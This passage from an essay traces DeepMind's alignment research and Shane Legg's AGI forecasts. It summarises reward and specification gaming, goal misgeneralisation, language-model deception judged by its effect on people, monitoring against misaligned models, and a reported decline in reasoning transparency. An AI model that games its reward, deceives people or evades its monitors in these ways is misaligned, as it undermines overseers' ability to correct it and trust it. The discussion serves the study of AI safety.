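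Krakovna, a co-author, continued to work on both side effects and faulty objectives. Side effects are hard to define because any penalty needs something to compare the world with. If a designer penalises every difference from what would have happened without the agent, a robot that puts out a kitchen fire could reduce its penalty by letting the kitchen burn down afterwards. Comparing the world with its starting state avoids this, but the starting state may not be desirable. Krakovna is also closely associated with specification gaming, which means meeting a stated objective literally without achieving what its designer wanted. The boat race is an example, although Leike and colleagues called it reward gaming.

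### Judging work that people can't check

Comparing clips works only if a person can tell which is better. Few people can judge machine code, and training a machine to write novels would be very slow if people had to read them all. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed that people train simpler agents first and use them as assistants.

For the novel, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so a person can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling. The person then uses their help to judge the novels and train the agent that writes them. A trained agent can in turn help evaluate a harder task, and so on, which is why the method is called recursive reward modelling.

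The proposal assumes that a model can learn what a user intends accurately enough from data, much as networks learned to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. It also assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Some problems in mathematics support this second assumption. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can take an enormous amount of time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.

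Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging the answer can be as hard as giving it. Leike and colleagues suggested also asking for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check. This helps only if people can tell a correct explanation from one that is merely persuasive, which is least certain in the cases where they need help.

The paper warns against treating its proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. Small mistakes by one assistant might grow as its judgments pass to the next agent. As an invented example, if each of ten stages kept 95% of what the user wanted and the losses multiplied, about 60% would remain. The user also has to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks.

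Leike and colleagues called reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They had evidence from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which combined human comparisons with recordings of expert play. When researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the predicted reward went up while the real game score collapsed. Continued human feedback can correct such errors in a video game, but it would come too late if the first error were a disaster.

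Leike and colleagues also did not address whose preferences an agent should follow, and considered only one agent with one user. They did require that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than unaligned ones, so that developers would have no reason to build unaligned agents. This was a sensible aim for a laboratory whose founders were then negotiating with Alphabet over who would control AGI, because a cheap method could spread even if those talks failed. The work also fitted Legg's "chicken and egg" answer of 2011, since researchers could test the method on existing agents.

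### Language models and learned goals

Most of this research assumed an agent that acts in a physical or simulated world. Language models, which learn to predict text, soon made that assumption look too narrow. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which Legg did not co-author, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues challenged the view that a system limited to text could do little harm. They argued that aligning language models was more urgent than people had thought, because the models were improving quickly and companies could deploy them faster than robots.

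Training data is one source of problems. A model that learns from the web learns the web's errors and biases, and Kenton and colleagues expected that later models would also train on text written by earlier ones. They were also concerned about deception. They said a system deceives a person if it leads them to respond as though something false were true, in a way that benefits the system, for example by raising its reward. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, which is useful because nobody knows how to tell whether a model has intentions.

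It also exposes a difficulty for reward modelling. If people reward answers that convince them, a model may learn to be convincing. Kenton and colleagues discussed this danger in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They noted that it is sometimes easier to convince people of a simple lie than of a complicated truth, but still thought it was probably better for agents to be able to debate.

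In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues described this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Legg is not an author of this paper either.

Their main example is an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot, navigating skilfully past obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. Following the expert and visiting the spheres correctly had earned the same reward in training, so nothing had forced the agent to learn one rather than the other.

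This differs from simple incompetence, which the agent showed when the researchers turned its view upside down and it got stuck. A capable system that pursues the wrong goal can do far more damage than one that stops working.

The same thing happened without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown values. Each example included questions about those values before the answer. When they prompted Gopher with 6 + 2, its output was "What's 6?" The examples were as consistent with a rule of always asking a question first as with the intended rule.

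More varied training can help. In a grid with apples, monsters and shields, an agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, because monsters had almost always been present during its training. Agents trained on 100-step games learned to switch to apples. But this fix works only if training includes the situation that matters, and the designers of a system more capable than themselves may not know what that situation is.

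Goal misgeneralisation weakens two arguments in the papers that Legg co-authored. In 2018 Leike and colleagues hoped that a correct reward would remove a whole class of safety problems, although they acknowledged that an agent might still fail to follow it. The gridworlds paper gave robustness lower priority because agents benefit from improving it, but the sphere-following agent had nothing to gain during training from learning the right goal. The concept soon spread beyond DeepMind, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as one of the two general ways that training for reward could produce misaligned agents.

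### What the team thought of the case for doom

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Members of DeepMind's Alignment Team recorded how far they agreed with each argument. Krakovna posted the results that August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

Eight people took part, without attaching their names to their answers. They disagreed on some points, and according to the post they spoke for neither DeepMind nor its other safety researchers. In a later discussion of the post, a team member said most of them thought it unlikely that survival would require a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by a small group that changes the whole situation, and that they also had ethical objections to thinking in those terms. A company like DeepMind would have a strong reason to reach AGI first and then act alone if it believed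 a pivotal act was necessary.

The exercise is weak evidence about how dangerous AGI is. The participants had chosen to work on alignment, which probably made them more worried than most AI researchers, but the most pessimistic researchers would tend not to work at a company building AGI. The exercise is better evidence of the team's culture. Staff at a Google subsidiary could publicly discuss whether their employer's main project might end in catastrophe, and every new project on the Alignment Team needed an explanation of how it would reduce that risk.

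### Did the toy problems matter?

A critic could say that most of the early work had little to do with AGI. The agents moved boxes around grids and played old video games, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. DeepMind staff conceded much of this. "AI Safety Gridworlds" says that its environments overlook problems that arise in complex tasks, and Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had tested recursive reward modelling and similar proposals only in "toy domains".

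Few ideas from early AGI safety research have had as large a practical effect as training from human preferences. Developers of language models adopted the method, using written answers in place of video clips. People compare two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score well. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022, and it became a standard part of making a language model into a useful assistant.

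DeepMind shared the credit with OpenAI, where the lead author, Christiano, worked, and the paper built on earlier methods for learning from human comparisons. The technique's effects went beyond safety, because a model that does what users ask is easier to sell. It helped make AI more profitable and probably increased the pressure to build stronger systems. Some of the old problems remained. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT among their examples of goal misgeneralisation, because it would give informative answers even when they were harmful.

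The gridworlds had less lasting influence. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* still used five of them in 2026, but added text versions based on realistic jobs such as moving a database or handling support tickets. Simple tests remain an easy way to find out whether a method fails, but passing them is weak evidence that it would work on a system that can write software or mislead its supervisors.

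### The plan in 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind later combined these ideas. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on technical defences against the first two. To prevent misuse, it proposes identifying dangerous capabilities early and then restricting access to them, supported by security measures and monitoring.

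Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. They first try to build an aligned model through robust training and "amplified oversight", which means helping people judge work they could not evaluate alone. Recursive reward modelling was an early proposal for doing this. In case this fails, they also surround the model with monitoring and access controls that could limit the harm from a misaligned system. Planning for failure is a significant change from 2018, when the hope was that a good enough reward model would solve most of the problems. A second line of defence is sensible if nobody can prove that the first one works, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at evading their monitors.

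In 2018, Leike and colleagues considered agents that look only one step ahead. Such agents have less reason to carry out harmful long-term plans, but the researchers expected them to perform worse. Google DeepMind now describes a newer form of this idea, a method called MONA, which combines short-term optimisation with approval that takes the longer term into account, so that any long-term planning remains understandable to people.

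The plan ends by sketching how developers could combine these measures into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. It does not offer a finished solution. Legg told Axios (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025) that no single step would make everything fine, but that it was also wrong to think nothing could help. He added that AGI would be a very powerful technology and "can and should be regulated".

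## Legg's predictions of when AGI would arrive

Legg has predicted nearly the same date for AGI for about 25 years. He settled on it while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Recalling when he first made the estimate, he said 1999 in a blog post at the end of 2010, but around 2001 in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

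Legg took from the book the idea that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. As both grow, algorithms that can use them become more valuable, so researchers have more reason to look for them. Better algorithms then make it worth paying for more computing power and data. He estimated that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

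### The 2009 forecast

Two months after the Halloween talk, Legg published *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), his yearly review of predictions. For a decade he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. Now he estimated how likely each year was. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the average was 2028, because he saw a fair chance that AGI would not arrive until the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

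Part of Legg's argument was about hardware. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and expected them to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Computers reached that speed slightly later than he expected, in 2022, when the American supercomputer Frontier became the first to pass 10^18 on the standard test.

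Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms. He again expected scientists to understand its reinforcement learning within ten years. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was much harder to understand, and he doubted that neuroscientists would help AGI researchers much with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would instead develop generative models (models that learn to produce data like their training data) powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

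This was a good guess. Large language models are generative models, and they appeared roughly on schedule, although none of the techniques Legg listed became the main way to build them. They also depended on the huge amount of text on the web. Legg did not mention the growth of data in his 2009 post, but he later described it as central to his reasoning from the start.

In an undated interview with Despres, apparently from about the same time, Legg also correctly predicted a boom in AI around 2020. He expected a decade of rapid progress to follow and thought things would get "really crazy" at some point between 2025 and 2040.

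Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, replied to the 2009 post that 90% confidence in such a narrow range needed a good explanation of why other well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He said few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. Shulman's argument was stronger, because a handful of people with the same unusual interests might easily share the same mistake.

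The blogger Al Fin, in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so AGI researchers would have no template to copy and would probably take longer. Human intelligence may not be algorithmic, but language models came to match people at many tasks without copying the brain.

### Two curves

Legg later described his distribution as log-normal. On 31 December 2011 he left it unchanged, assuming nothing "crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war. A log-normal curve is a bell curve stretched towards later dates. It suits waiting times because something expected in 15 years can come at most 15 years early but might come 50 years late. Two numbers define the curve, m for its centre and σ (sigma) for its spread.

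mean = e^(m + σ²/2)

mode = e^(m − σ²)

Counting from the start of 2010, Legg's mean is 18 years and his mode (the most likely date) is 15. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode is e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.35. The median, 18/e^(σ²/2), is then 16.9 years, so the cumulative probability reaches 50% at about the end of 2026. About 88% of the probability falls between 2018 and 2036, close to the 90% that Legg gave.

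The 2011 LessWrong interview, best known for Legg's answers on extinction, also contains a forecast for human-level AI, and it doesn't match the curve:

| Chance of human-level AI | 2009 curve | 2011 interview |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Late 2020 | 2018 |
| 50% | End of 2026 | 2028 |
| 90% | Mid-2036 | 2050 |

The 2009 curve gives a more than 99% chance of AGI by 2050. The interview's three dates almost exactly fit a wider log-normal curve, with a σ of about 0.63. Legg therefore endorsed two forecasts within a single year that had nearly the same median but differed on how late AGI might arrive. The interview forecast seems more sensible and addresses much of Shulman's complaint, but Legg had returned to the narrower one by December.

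### What other researchers expected

Even the wider forecast was early for its time. The Future of Humanity Institute surveyed people at a 2011 conference on the effects of AGI, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, according to AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts. The attendees probably took AGI more seriously than most researchers did. AI Impacts also describes a small informal survey, begun in 2012, in which AI researchers generally thought their subfields had come less than a tenth of the way to human-level intelligence.

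AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine learning researchers in 2022. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives their median date as about 2059, which was about eight years sooner than in a 2016 survey but still three decades later than Legg's prediction. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had both thought his prediction "pretty crazy". In 2023, both came to expect human-level AI within five to 20 years.

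Different definitions may explain some of the gap. According to Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom defined the target in their own survey as a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Many professions require physical work, so a machine could match people at every mental task and still not meet this definition.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012) discussed how often people predict that AGI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. This range is convenient because it is soon enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will check for a long time. In 2009 Legg's dates were 15 to 19 years away, which was another reason to distrust them. Unlike many forecasters, though, he kept roughly the same date as it came closer.

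### The proto-AGI prediction

In the December 2011 post, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all of them learned rather than programmed as rules. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. Researchers had trained separate systems for each of the abilities. Some recognised images or transcribed speech, OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and a robot hand had learned to handle a Rubik's Cube.

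The nearest match to Legg's prediction is Gato, which DeepMind published in May 2022. A single neural network played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It could not process sound, and it learned mainly by imitating recorded examples of each task, so there was little evidence that it could solve new problems. Legg's prediction mostly came true, about two and a half years late. Gato was a fairly small model that used existing techniques, so researchers could perhaps have built something like it in 2019, but Legg had predicted that such a system would actually exist by then.

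In the 2011 interview, Legg also suggested that a sign of AGI getting close would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer its understanding from one to another. DeepMind's Atari program learned from the screen but started afresh with each game. Gato could play many games with one network but showed little of the transfer Legg described.

### From "human level" to "minimal AGI"

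Legg did not define "roughly human level" in 2009, and in the 2011 interview he called "human level" a "rather vague term". He gave the mathematician Hannah Fry a much fuller account in Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything that human minds can achieve, including inventing new physics or composing great symphonies. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

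Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. Researchers first give the system a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how well people typically do. If it fails any of them, it is not AGI. If it passes them all, a team spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may examine the system's inner workings. If they find no such task, Legg would accept that the system is AGI for most practical purposes.

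This requires only modest skill but allows no gaps. In December 2025 Legg thought AI systems still failed because they were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, as people do in a new job. He also thought they were unreliable at visual reasoning, such as judging that the more distant of two cars is bigger even though it looks smaller. Two careful teams could date minimal AGI differently, because the result will depend partly on how hard each team looks for gaps and what it counts as typical.

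Legg treats the old and new targets as the same. He told Fry that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and that this forecast was on his blog from 2009. He had also given Patel almost the same definition in 2023, without the word "minimal". But in his early forecasts, Legg didn't say whether "human level" meant a typical person or a brilliant one. In the Halloween talk, he feared that superintelligence might soon follow human-level AI, so a listener could reasonably have expected more than minimal AGI, which he now says "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world". If the old target was closer to full AGI, his 50% date has slipped from 2028 to between about 2031 and 2034.

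The definition mattered in September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Some evidence supported their claims. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

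Legg disagreed with both men, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story. He found the models impressive, but did not think they met even OpenAI's definition of AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He works for a competitor, but he had set out his test nine months before Astra's release. In 2009 he had predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it, and he now denied that it had arrived.

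Legg was speaking as Google DeepMind launched an institute to debate AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) describes the launch. The company defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which sounds more like Legg's full AGI than his minimal one.

### The same date with fewer years left

Public forecasts by Legg from the decade after 2011 are hard to find. The next clear one, from February 2022, is in *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast. Legg said he had always felt there was a 50-50 chance of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish", and that if it didn't come within a decade it might take three. The 2030 estimate was a little later than his earlier one. In a later episode, Hassabis said he wouldn't be very surprised if AGI came in the next decade or two.

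Legg had returned to a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 when he spoke to Patel in October 2023, and he repeated that forecast in December 2025 and September 2026. Keeping the same probability as 2028 approached meant he had become more confident that AGI would arrive in the time remaining. Similarly, someone who gives a bus a 50% chance of arriving within ten minutes, and still gives it 50% after nine minutes without a bus, has become far more confident that it will arrive in the last minute.

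The 2009 curve put the chance of AGI by the end of 2025 at 44% and by the end of 2028 at 63%, so the chance of it arriving in the three years between was 19%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, that chance rises to 34%, which is 19% divided by the remaining 56%.

| If AGI has not arrived by | Curve's chance by end of 2028 | Legg's forecast around then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 56% | 50% by about 2030 |
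| End of 2023 | 48% | 50% by 2028 |
| End of 2025 | 34% | 50% by 2028 |

Legg's estimate was slightly below his curve in 2022, matched it in 2023, and was well above it by the end of 2025. The wider curve from the 2011 interview gives only 19% in the last row. Raising 34% to 50% requires evidence that would be about twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. That seems a modest adjustment after several years of fast progress in language models.

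His next change was much bigger. According to the news aggregator Digg, on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028, then 13 months away, at about 65%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the 2009 curve gives it about a 13% chance of arriving in 2027. Raising that to 65% requires evidence about 12 times as likely if AGI will arrive that year as if it won't.

Recent progress may justify Legg's new forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that experienced forecasters and AI experts had mostly expected too little, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. But Legg's new forecast depends almost entirely on recent evidence and hardly at all on the curve he originally relied on, so AGI in 2027 would be little evidence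 that his original reasoning was right.

Legg's 2009 forecast has held up well so far. It gave about an even chance that AGI would not have arrived by now, so AGI's absence counts only slightly against him. The forecast already looks closer than the 2011 conference-goers' median of 2050, since well-informed people now argue about whether AGI is here. A 50% forecast is hard to refute. Legg told Patel that someone was sure to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, though he had only ever said 50%. Whether AGI arrives by 2036, the upper end of his 90% range, will be a better test.

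### Solving alignment by 2028

Legg also made a prediction about alignment, telling TIME in 2023 that there was a 70% chance it would be solved by 2028. He had become much more hopeful since the Halloween talk, which ended with no practical theory of Friendly AI in sight.

Legg's 2023 estimates imply a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) of AGI by 2028 with alignment unsolved, if the arrival of AGI and the solution of alignment are independent. With the 65% from November 2026, the chance would be about 20%. The two are probably not independent, however. Legg told Patel that a deeply ethical system needs a good model of the world and reliable reasoning, which improve as AI becomes more capable, so the advances that bring AGI might also help align it. But early AGI would leave less time for safety research.

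Legg prefers to have the system reason step by step before it acts, working out its options, their likely consequences and which option is most ethical, while people check the reasoning. Patel objected that a system could understand ethics very well and still not follow the principles its makers had chosen. Legg replied that people would have to specify the principles and keep checking that the system followed them.

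Much therefore depends on the checking, and people can check only reasoning they can read. Legg acknowledged in 2025 that they must also make sure the reasoning accurately reflects what the system is trying to do. According to 凤凰网, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning. They thought developers could still build more capable models safely if they designed them to be transparent, but that competition might weaken the incentive to do so.
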